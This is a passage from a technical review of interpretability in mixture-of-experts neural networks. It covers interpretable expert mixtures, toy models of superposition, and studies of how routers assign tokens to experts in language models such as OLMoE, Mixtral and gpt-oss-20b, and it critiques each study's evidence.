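An ordinary neural network had an error of 458, while a neural additive model and a single linear model both had errors of about 1,500. The network gate recovers much of the lost accuracy, but a person can then read only the formula that produced a prediction and not why the gate chose it, whereas a model with a linear gate is readable throughout. On several forecasting tasks the linear gate was just as accurate, so how much accuracy a readable gate loses depends on the data.

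For electricity use, Ismail and colleagues print an entire model with two experts. The gate compares two linear scores, based on three past readings and the experts' recent errors, and then applies one of these formulas:

$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} -0.049\,x_{t-1} - 0.29\,x_{t-2} + 1.17\,x_{t-3} & \text{(expert 1)}\\ -0.081\,x_{t-1} - 0.23\,x_{t-2} + 1.13\,x_{t-3} & \text{(expert 2)}\end{cases}$$

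Anyone can check a prediction from this model by hand, but the formulas are so similar that it is hard to say what distinguishes the two experts.

Ismail and colleagues also tested whether explanations of this kind help people. Fifteen participants saw an input and an explanation, then said whether a given change would raise the predicted sales, lower them or leave them the same. They were right 69 per cent of the time with explanations from the mixture, and 42 per cent with estimated Shapley values for an ordinary network. This is better evidence than most papers on readable models offer, but the study was small and compared explanations of two different models. The mixture had a linear gate, and mixtures with linear gates had roughly two to three times the network's error on these data.

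*Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Brüggenjürgen, Schaaf and colleagues, 2022) simplifies the gate further. The gate is linear and can be limited to two features, so that a flat map shows which tree handles which inputs. The researchers used three trees, each at most two questions deep. With the two-feature gate, the model beat single trees up to four questions deep on six of eight datasets. It classified 68 per cent of steel-plate defects correctly, compared with 61 per cent for the best single tree and 78 per cent for a forest of 100 trees. The comparison somewhat favours the mixture, because the researchers tuned its settings extensively and left the single trees at their defaults.

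Two features are not always enough for the gate. On a car-quality dataset, accuracy was 78 per cent with the two-feature gate and 88 per cent with a gate that used all the features. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues also note that each tree's rules apply only in its own region, and that the map can mislead for inputs near a border.

*A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) combines different kinds of experts under a linear gate. One kind is a shallow decision tree. Another, a linear support vector machine, separates classes with a straight boundary. The third, quadratic discriminant analysis, fits a bell-shaped cloud to each class and draws a curved boundary. The gate's choices therefore give some indication of the shape of the data. When predicting income from census records, the gate sent 90 per cent of cases to the straight-boundary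 expert. On data from a reinforcement-learning task, it sent every case to the tree, so the mixture had collapsed to one expert.

Accuracy was mostly similar to using a mixture of trees alone. On the income data, the best figures were 0.850 and 0.849. Whenever one expert handled over 90 per cent of cases, Chatterjee and colleagues also trained that expert by itself and reported the better of the two accuracies, which slightly inflates the method's results. Each prediction is an average of all the experts' probabilities, weighted by the gate, so the most heavily weighted expert alone doesn't fully explain it. The researchers acknowledge they have not tested whether people find the explanations useful.

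| Model | What a person can read in the experts | What a person can read in the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Additive Experts | A band of possible contributions for each feature | Little, except by isolating pairs of features |
| Interpretable Mixture of Experts, network gate | The formula or tree behind each prediction | Nothing directly |
| Interpretable Mixture of Experts, linear gate | The formula or tree behind each prediction | One weight per input for each expert |
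| Mixture of Decision Trees, two-feature gate | A short list of rules | A map |
| Heterogeneous mixture | Rules, straight boundaries or curved ones | One weight per input for each expert |

Of these models, a mixture of trees with a two-feature gate is the easiest to follow from input to prediction, so it is a good choice if it is accurate enough for the task. Neural Additive Experts suit someone who wants a plot for each feature and accepts that the gate is hard to interpret.

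### Inputs with names

All of these designs explain a prediction in terms of the input columns. Agarwal and colleagues point out that linear models, small trees and additive models are interpretable only if their input features are. For example, one dataset that Xiong and colleagues used contains card transactions, and 28 of its 30 features are weighted mixtures of unnamed measurements. Their model detects fraud well and produces a band for every feature, but a band for such a mixture gives a bank customer no usable reason for a prediction.

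The coordinates of a language model's hidden state have no names. A gate like the one in Neural Additive Experts would also be very large, since its size grows with the square of the number of features. With four experts per coordinate and encodings of 128 numbers, it would add about 26 billion parameters to every layer of a model with hidden states as long as Kimi K3's (7,168 numbers). Concept features from a sparse autoencoder could serve as the named inputs instead, provided tests confirmed that their names were accurate.

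## Toy models of how experts store features

Checking whether a network's concept features overlap requires knowing what those features are, and nobody has a complete list for any language model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this problem by training very small networks on made-up data in which each number stands for one concept. They could then read the direction of every concept feature from the weights. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, extended the method to mixture-of-experts networks and compared them with dense models.

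### Two concepts in one dimension

The toy network compresses a list *x* of *n* concept features into a hidden vector *h* of *m* numbers, then tries to restore the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Column *i* of the matrix *W*, written $W_i$, is the direction in which the network stores feature *i*. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

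Suppose a network has to store two features in one dimension. It can store them in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$, and read them back as $h$ and $-h$. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both readings are correct. If both features are present at strength 1, they cancel out and the network misses both.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates when it is worthwhile for two features to share one dimension, assuming each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Sharing the dimension gives an expected squared error of 2*p*², while storing one feature and always reporting the other as absent gives *p*. Sharing is therefore better whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.1, for example, the errors are 0.02 and 0.1. This advantage depends on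 the ReLU, because a purely linear readout explains at most half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension a feature gets with

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{(W_i \cdot W_1)^2 + (W_i \cdot W_2)^2 + \dots + (W_i \cdot W_n)^2}$$

Here $\|W_i\|$ is the length of $W_i$, and the denominator is the sum of its squared overlaps with the directions of all the features, including its own. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and one the network has not learned scores 0. In the opposed pair, each feature scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The scores add up to at most the number of dimensions.

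Elhage and colleagues expected concepts to share neurons less in mixtures than in dense networks. A dense layer computes every neuron on every input, even though most concepts are absent from most inputs, so it gains by having rare concepts share neurons. A mixture avoids much of that wasted computation. For example, it need not run neurons that deal with German on French text, so it can dedicate them to German with little extra computation.

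### Confining the interference

Chaudhari and colleagues trained mixtures in which every expert is a small network of this kind with its own *W* and *b*. A linear router takes *x* as input, selects *k* experts and averages their reconstructions using its weights.

Their smaller comparison had 20 features, each present 10 per cent of the time and each 30 per cent less important than the one before. The dense model had a width of 6. The mixture had three experts of width 2, one of which ran on each input, so the two models stored the same number of parameters, apart from the router. The dense model learned 10 features and the mixture learned 8.

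Any two features in the dense model can interfere with each other, which makes 45 possible pairs. In the mixture, only features in the same expert can interfere. If its 8 features were divided 3, 3 and 2, for example, only 7 pairs could. Some features inside the experts did overlap. The design prevents interference between experts, because when only one expert runs, its output isn't mixed with any other.

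The larger comparison had 100 equally important features and four models with 20 dimensions in total:

| Model | Width of each expert | Experts run per input | Dimensions used per input | Possible sets of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – | 20 | – |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 45 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 | 15,504 |

The squared lengths of an expert's columns add up to roughly the number of features it stores, since a learned feature has a length of about 1. Chaudhari and colleagues divide this total by the expert's width and average over the *N* experts:

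$$\text{features per dimension} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{e=1}^{N} p_e\,\frac{\|W^e\|^2}{m}$$

When a model stores more than one feature per dimension, features must be sharing dimensions. The dense model stored the most features per dimension, and the number fell with each increase in the number of experts. The mixture-of-experts models tended to store about one feature per dimension.

The comparison among the three mixtures is less reliable than the comparison with the dense model, because the paper describes $p_e$ as both the probability that expert *e* runs and its average router weight. The probabilities add up to *k*, so using them makes the formula an ordinary average. The weights add up to 1, so using them would give that average divided by *k*. Since *k* rises from 1 to 5 across the mixtures, the measure would fall even if the experts stored features in the same way. This doesn't affect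 the comparison between the four-expert mixture and the dense model, because that mixture has *k* = 1.

The paper attributes the reduced overlap to routing sparsity, but this experiment kept *k*/*N* between 0.2 and 0.25 while varying the number of experts and their width. The measure also omits interference between experts. When several experts run, the model averages their reconstructions, so a false reading from one expert can distort a feature that another has stored cleanly.

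### Gradual instead of sharp transitions

A dense toy model can drop a feature, store it in a shared dimension, or give it its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues found that small models switch abruptly between these outcomes as features become rarer or change in importance. In the example with two features, the better arrangement changes when *p* passes one half, because the two error curves cross there.

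Chaudhari and colleagues looked for the same switches in mixtures with two or three features, experts one or two dimensions wide, and one expert running at a time. At each setting they trained ten models and kept the best. The dense models showed clear boundaries, which mostly disappeared in models with two or three experts. Some experts still resembled the dense model but changed more gradually, and the others had much less overlap throughout.

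The low overlap is partly due to extra space, because the tests matched models by the width active on each input and every added expert brought more dimensions. The blurred boundaries may also be partly due to unstable training. In several of the mixtures, a range of settings produced an irregular mix of dropped, shared and dedicated features. The diagrams show how the trained mixtures stored features, but not which arrangement would have been best.

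Gradual change also occurs in dense models. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained dense toy models on 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 present at a time. The share of features stored rose continuously with model width until the models stored them all. At smaller widths, each feature was still either well represented or almost absent, so the number of stored features can change smoothly even when few features are partly stored.

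The sharp transitions gave Elhage and colleagues hope that every model might have some regime with no superposition. But if the change in mixtures is gradual, adding experts could keep reducing the overlap without ever eliminating it.

### The price in reconstruction

The dense model with 20 dimensions reconstructed the 100 features better than all three mixtures at every level of feature sparsity, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. If each feature is present 10 per cent of the time, an input contains ten of them on average. A mixture has only four or five dimensions to represent them, and it cannot reconstruct features that the chosen experts have not stored.

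Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that sparse routing may make models more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". Their results don't support this at equal total parameters, where the model with the most overlap between features was also the most accurate. The claim is more plausible at equal computation, since the dense model used four or five times as many dimensions on each input. In the tests that matched active width, adding experts lowered the average loss, but those models had only two or three features, and the mixtures stored more parameters.

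Among the three mixtures, those with less measured overlap had lower loss. But the number of possible sets of experts also rose from 4 to 15,504, which could have improved the reconstruction by itself.

Dense models can also trade accuracy for interpretability. Elhage and colleagues note that a penalty on the hidden vector easily removes superposition from their toy models but raises the loss. A better test of mixtures would therefore compare them with dense models penalized until their features overlap as little as the mixtures' features do.

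In theory, a mixture can avoid both overlap and error. If at most *m* of the *n* features are present together, a designer can provide one expert of width *m* for every set of *m* features. Chaudhari and colleagues describe this construction, which needs $\binom{n}{m}$ experts. With 100 features and at most five present together, that is about 75 million experts.

### What the trained experts stored

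Chaudhari and colleagues call an expert specialised if it stores certain features with little overlap and the router sends it inputs that contain only those features. They trained two sets of 100 models, each model with 100 features and ten experts of width 10. In one set the router started from ordinary random weights, while in the other each expert's row in the router started aligned with a particular group of features.

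With ordinary initialization, 461 of the 1,000 experts stored no feature cleanly, 387 stored one and 152 stored more. Experts stored an average of 0.7 features cleanly, though each had room for ten. Aligned initialization raised the average to 1.0. Experts kept only the most important features clean, and when all features were equally important, they put all of them in superposition.

Routing was also only loosely specialised. From the ordinary start, an expert with one clean feature ran on 9.6 per cent of all inputs, 17.9 per cent of inputs that contained its feature, usually alongside others, and 67 per cent of inputs that contained only that feature. Most inputs with the feature therefore went to other experts, and an analyst who relied on that expert to detect the concept would usually miss it.

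### What changes in a language model

"Monosemantic" in this paper means that features overlap little, not that each neuron responds to one concept. Suppose two features lie along perpendicular directions, each on its own neuron, and we rotate both by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, although the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. The toy experts have no activation function between *W* and $W^{\top}$, so such a rotation doesn't change their output, and nothing in training favours neurons with a single meaning. Finding out whether experts in large models have such neurons requires direct tests, such as the probes in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026).

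The toy model simplifies both the router's input and the experts' output. Its router receives the features themselves, with a separate number for each concept, while a language model's router receives a hidden state in which concepts may already overlap. The toy model's output also has a separate place for every feature. Real experts add their outputs to a residual stream shared with every other expert and layer, so concepts that never interfere inside an expert can still interfere once they leave it.

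Toy experts also only store features and read them back, whereas real experts compute new ones. Shi and colleagues review results showing that computing takes more width than storing. For certain families of yes-or-no tasks, the width needed to store the answers grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks, but the width needed to compute them must grow slightly faster than the square root of that number.

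Unlike real concepts, the invented features are independent of one another. Elhage and colleagues found that features that always occur together tend to get perpendicular directions, while features that never occur together tend to get opposite ones. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) adds that overlap between correlated features can make reconstruction more accurate, because the presence of one is evidence for the other.

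One small study has looked for similar differences in language models. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a dense model and a mixture on scientific papers, code and stories. Each model had five layers, and both had the same number of active parameters. They then trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one dictionary. The crosscoder produced 18,940 shared concept features, 3,226 that belonged mainly to the dense model and 910 that belonged mainly to the mixture.

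They conclude that the mixture learned fewer but more specialised features. The counts support the claim of fewer features, but the features particular to the mixture were active more often than the shared ones, which is hard to reconcile with greater specialisation. They did not examine what the features meant. Some features counted as shared pointed in opposite directions in the two models, so the counts are uncertain.

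### Clean storage and mixed topics

An expert can store its features cleanly and still serve unrelated topics. Suppose an expert of width 2 stores legal citations along one direction and flower names along a perpendicular one. Each feature has a full dimension to itself, so the expert is perfectly monosemantic by the toy study's measure. It is still polysemantic in its inputs, since the router sends it both contracts and gardening advice. The measure describes only how an expert arranges its features, not whether they share a subject.

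Chaudhari and colleagues produced something close to this in a mixture with 20 features and four experts. They started each expert with five random features, and each expert stored the most important of its five without overlap from other features, even though the five were unrelated.

*RouterInterp* explains why training might favour mixed groups. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert's dimensions with little interference, just as the opposed pair fails only when both features are present. Contracts and gardening advice rarely appear in the same text, whereas two concepts from contract law often do. A router that spreads related concepts over several experts and groups unrelated ones together would therefore reduce interference within each expert, but it would also make each expert harder to describe briefly.

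The paper's measurements on the open model gpt-oss-20b fit this account. For each expert, the researchers took the 20 concept features that best predicted its selection and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with one group if they all concerned a single coherent subject and about 16.6 if they were assigned at random.

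## What routing records show about specialisation

A routing record lists the experts that the router picked for each token in each layer, and the weight it gave each one. The records are easy to collect because the router computes this information anyway, and researchers have based many claims about specialisation on them.

A routing record shows that an expert ran, but not what it computed. Suppose a developer makes eight copies of one feed-forward network and trains only a router, which learns to send code to expert 1 and French to expert 2. The record would show strong specialisation, even though all eight experts compute the same function. Conversely, two experts that run on exactly the same tokens might transform them quite differently.

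### What a count measures

*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the router chose each expert first for each vocabulary item. In layer 7 of the paper's model, one expert received every "Sunday", "Tuesday" and "Christmas" in the sample. Another received 98 per cent of occurrences of "Jesus", and a third received 91 per cent of "brother" and 78 per cent of "daughter".

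Even at these percentages, such words can make up a small share of an expert's tokens. With 64 experts in the layer, an average expert is the first choice for 15,625 tokens in every million. If "Sunday" occurs 50 times in that million and every occurrence goes to the same expert, it makes up only 0.3 per cent of that expert's tokens.

*Self-Routing* (2026), which tests a router without parameters of its own, counts in the other direction, listing the 20 tokens that each expert received most often in about 4.5 million positions of web text. From the middle layers on, the lists show stable groups such as punctuation, function words and numbers, all of which are common in any text. The two counts could therefore suggest different specialisms for the same expert, such as weekdays in one and commas in the other.

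For whole domains, such as code or law, the two directions give the same ratio:

$$\frac{p(\text{domain}\mid\text{expert})}{p(\text{domain})} = \frac{p(\text{expert}\mid\text{domain})}{p(\text{expert})}$$

If an expert processes 12.5 per cent of all tokens but 25 per cent of code tokens, the ratio of the second figure to the first is 2, so code's share of the expert's tokens is twice its share of the whole collection.

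Measured specialisation also depends on the unit counted. An expert that handles only articles and prepositions is highly specialised by token but would run about equally often on law, biology and philosophy, so a count by domain would show no specialisation. Routers can also assign different units, and in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024), those that assigned whole sequences to experts produced very different patterns from those that assigned single tokens.

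### Tokens or topics

Early counts found that experts specialised by token more than by topic. In Google's ST-MoE (2022), some experts mostly processed punctuation, and others mostly processed articles or numbers. To look for specialisation by topic, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, measured how often each of the eight experts in Mixtral's first, middle and last layers ran on different parts of the Pile. The distributions were very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and only a set of computer-generated maths problems differed slightly. In samples of text, occurrences of the word "self" in Python often went through the same expert, as did indentation in code.

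They also counted how often consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert. Random choice would give 12.5 per cent. The figure was about 14 per cent in the first layer, 24 to 28 per cent in the middle layer and 20 to 26 per cent in the last. Neighbouring tokens are usually different words, so the later routers probably respond to context as well as to the word itself.

*OpenMoE* (2024) reported that a given token always went to the same expert, whatever the context. These assignments formed very early in training and hardly changed afterwards, even when the developers cut the share of code in the data from 52 to 20 per cent and switched to another training objective. The developers suggest that an expert handles a token badly if it has never been trained on it, so training sends the token back to its usual expert.

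Later studies found that the role of context depends on the layer. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) compared programs that a model had written from the same opening. Where the programs had different tokens, their sets of experts had an overlap of about 0.09 (1 means identical) in the first layer. In a middle layer the overlap was 0.22, or 14 times what random choice would give. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept the word the same and changed the context. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, "apple" used largely the same experts in everyday text as in a programming context, but the overlap fell in later layers. They attribute OpenMoE's result to insufficient training, while *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality* suggests that OpenMoE's developers missed the effect of context because they didn't separate the layers.

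*RouterInterp* measures how well different kinds of information predict the router's choices. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a predictor finds most of an expert's tokens with few false alarms.

| Information used | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Concept features from a sparse autoencoder | 0.740 | 0.730 |

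Token lists are a fair guide to OLMoE's experts but a poor guide to gpt-oss-20b's. In gpt-oss-20b, the current token was most informative at layer 4, the earliest layer tested, with a score of 0.472.

Some models show topic patterns. In OLMoE's first layer, Muennighoff and colleagues found one expert that ran on nearly all tokens from arXiv, where an even spread would give 12.5 per cent. Tokens from general web text spread much more evenly across the experts. The same count on Mixtral showed hardly any preferences, as Mixtral's developers had also found. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick list DeepSeek-V3 as another model in which different domains activate markedly different experts.

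An expert's specialisation in a topic may partly be specialisation in that topic's vocabulary. The OLMoE expert that handled family words was among the three most active experts on books in its layer. Another, active on both arXiv papers and code, handled terms such as "GHz" and "sq".

*RouterInterp* repeated Mixtral's test on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. A few experts strongly preferred code or arXiv papers, but for most pairs of an expert and a part of the Pile, the ratio defined above was close to or below 1. The paper counts this as evidence against the idea that each expert serves one broad domain. The evidence is limited because the Pile is divided by source rather than topic. An expert in medical vocabulary, for instance, would run on research abstracts, web pages and court opinions.

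### Why the models differ

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's experts are so alike because they began as copies of one dense model, Mistral 7B. Training may not make experts very different if they all start out the same. *Nexus* (2024) instead copied experts from several dense models, each trained on a different domain. In the combined model, each domain's expert received the largest share of that domain's tokens, and a code expert added later received 69 per cent of code tokens. Copying therefore doesn't rule out specialisation if the copies differ to begin with, though the Nexus router also had information about each domain.

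Load balancing is the better-tested explanation, because Qiu and colleagues changed only how the training software counted tokens for the balancing penalty. With counts from each micro-batch, no expert received more than 15 per cent of code or maths tokens. With counts from the full batch, many experts received over 20 per cent of maths tokens. Related subjects also came to share experts. Chinese law and Chinese literature had many of their most-used experts in common, but hardly any in common with code. *RouterInterp* adds that when balancing spreads each topic over all the experts, every expert has to handle many topics.

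The timing of the change mattered as well. Qiu and colleagues trained a model for 100,000 steps and switched to full-batch counts at different points:

| Switch to full-batch counts | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Never | 7.383 |
| After 50,000 steps | 7.322 |
| After 30,000 steps | 7.297 |
| After 10,000 steps | 7.283 |
| From the start | 7.199 |

Switching from micro-batch to full-batch counts after only a tenth of the training recovered little more than half of the benefit of using full-batch counts from the start. This fits OpenMoE's finding that routers settle early in training. In a shorter run, weakening the micro-batch penalty instead brought at most about a tenth of the gain from full-batch counts.

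Batch size might also explain DeepSeek-V3's topic patterns. According to Qiu and colleagues, the model's developers balanced the load across experts over the whole batch of each training step.

The type of router also affects how experts specialise. *ReMoE* compares its gradual gate with an ordinary top-k router in small models with eight experts. Most experts ran about equally often on every domain under the top-k router, but under the gradual gate one expert in a middle layer received more than half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

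Removing the balancing penalty may not be enough to make experts specialise in recognisable tasks. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reports that routing stayed diffuse with or without the penalty. Each task went mainly to one expert only when the researchers added a separate training objective for this. Accuracy was about the same in all three cases, so at least in that setting, ordinary training did little to favour specialisation by task.

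### The Standing Committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a small group of experts dominates every domain. They call this group the Standing Committee. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which they sorted into nine domains such as physics, law and business, and the humanities. They found the committee of each layer in four steps:

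1. Record the router's probabilities for all experts, by default at the last token of each question.
2. Average the probabilities within each domain and rank the experts.
3. Keep the experts that rank in the top *k* in more than 80 per cent of domains, which here means at least eight of the nine.
4. Among these, keep every expert that no other expert beats on both average rank and steadiness of rank.

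In all three models tested, the top *k* experts hardly changed from one domain to another. The average overlap, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either, was about 0.87. In OLMoE, where *k* is 8, two sets that share seven experts have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs of domains must have shared at least seven. DeepSeek-V2-Lite showed the same pattern even though it has two shared experts for common work.

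| Model | Layers | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight | Layers where the share exceeds half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 16 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 5 |

The committee receives most of the routing weight in only 15 of 90 layers, by Wang, Xu and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it does so consistently. Much of its share also follows from its size. The largest committee share in DeepSeek-V2-Lite is 70.5 per cent, for a committee of four, but any four of the six chosen experts would hold 66.7 per cent if all six were weighted equally. OLMoE's committees of three hold 44 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for any three of eight equally weighted experts.

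Reading the router at the last token probably makes the domains look more alike than they are, because multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, such as "Answer:", whatever the subject. To check whether the format was responsible, the researchers repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web pages in ten languages, sorted into four groups. They again found committees of one to four experts, but the experts were mostly different. The paper lists 28 members of web-text committees across 14 layers. Eight of them were also on the MMLU committee for the same layer, compared with about one expected by chance. This suggests some common core, but most of the committee depends on the kind of text.

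Committee membership also depends on *k*, the number of experts used per token. When the researchers ran OLMoE with six experts per token instead of eight, the new committees included only 39 per cent of the original members. With four experts per token, they included 17 per cent.

In OLMoE and Qwen3, the routers repeatedly sent words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" to the same experts in the committee across domains, but scattered technical terms over many experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the committee controls reasoning and grammar. The counts are consistent with this, but they would look the same if the committee merely handled common words.

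The researchers also suppressed the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39 per cent to 12 per cent for an early layer and 3 per cent for a late one. With the late layer's committee suppressed, the model was right on only about 5 per cent of the questions it still answered, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The damage therefore seems to go beyond lost knowledge or reasoning. The study did not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts, so it doesn't show that suppressing the committee is more damaging.

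### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain such patterns by the geometry of hidden states. If *P* is the router's matrix and $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the hidden states of two tokens, they prove that

$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\| \;\le\; \|P\Pi_r\|\,\|\Pi_r(h_i-h_j)\| + \|P(I-\Pi_r)(h_i-h_j)\|$$

Here $\Pi_r$ projects a vector onto the *r* directions in which the hidden states vary most, and $\|P\Pi_r\|$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch the result. The last term covers the remaining directions and is small if the hidden states vary little along them. In that case, two tokens that are close along the main directions must get similar scores.

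Hidden states can get the same router scores without being similar. If a router scores two experts using the weight rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the second coordinate of the hidden state has no effect. The hidden states (0.5, 4) and (0.5, −4) therefore get the same scores, even though they are far apart.

The researchers checked this at the middle layer of five trained models, using all pairs of tokens within a sample of 16 web texts. They plotted the distance between each pair's hidden states against the distance between its scores, and the plots had a triangular shape. Pairs with similar hidden states always had similar scores, but some pairs with very different hidden states did too. The paper's summary calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert usage, but the bound and the plots support only "sufficient".

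Similar scores can still lead to different experts, because a small change can reverse the order of two experts that are nearly tied. When the researchers kept only the 1,200 most important of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert stayed the same for most tokens, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40 per cent of them. The top-ranked expert may therefore reflect the main content of a hidden state, while lower-ranked ones often depend on details.

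The same relationship appeared in whole texts. The researchers averaged the hidden states within each of 100 general web texts and 100 mathematical ones. Texts with similar averages used similar experts, and a general text and a mathematical one tended to be less alike than two texts of the same kind. A simple explanation for the topic patterns in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 is that texts from different domains have different hidden states, so they reach different experts.

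Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick infer that specialisation comes from the hidden states, not the routing design. That goes a little too far, since *P* determines which differences between hidden states affect the scores, and Qiu and colleagues changed the degree of specialisation just by changing how training balanced the router.

### How balancing hides what a batch has in common

The proof about load balancing shows how this can happen. Suppose every hidden state in a batch is $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is a part they all share and the individual parts $\xi_i$ average out to zero. When scores are small, softmax is nearly linear, and the average probability of expert *e* over the batch is

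$$\bar{p}_e \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{(P\mu)_e - \overline{P\mu}}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of experts, $(P\mu)_e$ is the score that the shared part gives expert *e*, and $\overline{P\mu}$ is the average of these scores over all experts. The load is even only if the shared part gives every expert the same score. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which experts rank highest, so the shared part then has no influence on routing.

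With four experts, for example, if the part shared by every text in a batch adds 0.2 to the score of expert 1 and nothing to the others, that expert's average probability rises from 0.25 to about 0.29. The balancing penalty works against this bias, so a batch of only code trains the router to ignore whether a text is code. In a mixed batch, only some of the texts are code, so the router can still use that distinction.

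The proof assumes that scores are small and that only a simplified balancing penalty shapes the router during training, so the effect should be partial in real models. gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, provides some evidence for the effect. In the model's later layers, the hidden states of a text's tokens become more alike, but the router's outputs do not, because the router responds only weakly to the direction the hidden states share. Two models without a balancing loss, Trinity Mini and Moonlight, showed no such effect. However, their developers also used a different training algorithm, and Trinity's hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress. Training the same model with and without the penalty would better test whether the penalty causes the effect.

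### The same question, different experts

If experts specialised by subject matter, two solutions to the same problem should use similar experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this with 30 questions from a student mathematics competition. They ran solutions written by 60 language models through three mixture-of-experts models and recorded which experts each model used. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 per cent of the routing, then compared these sets.

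The sets of experts used for different models' solutions to the same question overlapped by about 60 per cent, so two sets of equal size shared three quarters of their experts. The overlap was about the same for one model's solutions to different questions, and considerably higher for one model's two attempts at the same question. The results were similar in every layer.

Which model wrote a solution therefore affected routing about as much as which question it answered. Models differ in wording, layout and the length of their reasoning, and the hidden states that the router receives reflect these differences. The test doesn't show that the question is irrelevant, because the researchers never compared solutions that differed in both model and question. If those overlapped by much less than 60 per cent, the question would matter. All the texts were competition mathematics, so the experiment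 provides little evidence about differences between broad domains.

### Prompts and answers

Routing on a prompt can be a poor guide to routing on the answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave the model Ling-mini pairs of related requests. One pair asked about different concepts in the same style, another asked for a plain and a mathematical explanation of one concept, and a third asked for solutions to competition problems in different languages. While the model read the prompts, it used nearly identical experts for both requests in each pair. Once it began to write, its routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and routing on the prompts did not predict which pairs would diverge.

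In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, even unrelated prompts used almost the same experts. Researchers compared a difficult exam question with an encyclopedia passage about the Wimbledon tennis tournament. In the deepest layers, the model routed the two texts almost identically while reading them, but the routing diverged as the model worked on an answer to the exam question.

They suggest this happens because gpt-oss-20b begins every answer with much the same words. Late layers prepare the next output, so their hidden states would become similar whatever the prompt was about. Two observations support this explanation. The effect weakened when they removed the formatting that marks a text as a user's request, and they saw no comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5, which does not write out its reasoning before answering.

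The Standing Committee study used other models, but it measured routing at the end of a prompt, where this kind of convergence could occur. Measuring routing while the models generate their answers might show less agreement between domains.

### Experts with overlapping inputs

A token usually goes to several experts. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) tested whether each of these experts deals with a different part of the hidden state. For each expert, they took the tokens that the router sent to it and found the 128 directions that best describe how those tokens' hidden states vary. They then compared experts in 18 layers of six models.

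The directions of two experts differed about as much as the directions of a single expert and a small neighbourhood of its own tokens. The median ratio of the first difference to the second was 0.97, but it would be well above 1 if the experts handled separate regions of the input. The comparison ignores the average position of each expert's tokens, so the experts might still divide the inputs by average position.

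The experts overlap, but the router's choices are far from random. When Tian, Xu and Li replaced a token's experts with others that were used about as often, the new experts' directions left a median of 1.28 times as much of the hidden state unexplained as the original experts' directions did. The test somewhat favours the original experts, because each expert's directions come from tokens the router had already sent to it.

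To find out whether the chosen experts complement one another, the researchers measured how much each one adds. If $\rho(S)$ is the share of the hidden state that a set of experts *S* leaves unexplained, the novelty of another expert *c* is

$$q(c \mid S) = \frac{\rho(S) - \rho(S \cup \{c\})}{\rho(S)}$$

If the first experts leave 50 per cent unexplained and adding *c* reduces this to 40 per cent, the novelty of *c* is 0.2. Each chosen expert was compared with the highest-scoring expert the router had rejected. This comparison was made twice, once alongside the experts the router had ranked above the chosen one and once alongside substitutes for them.

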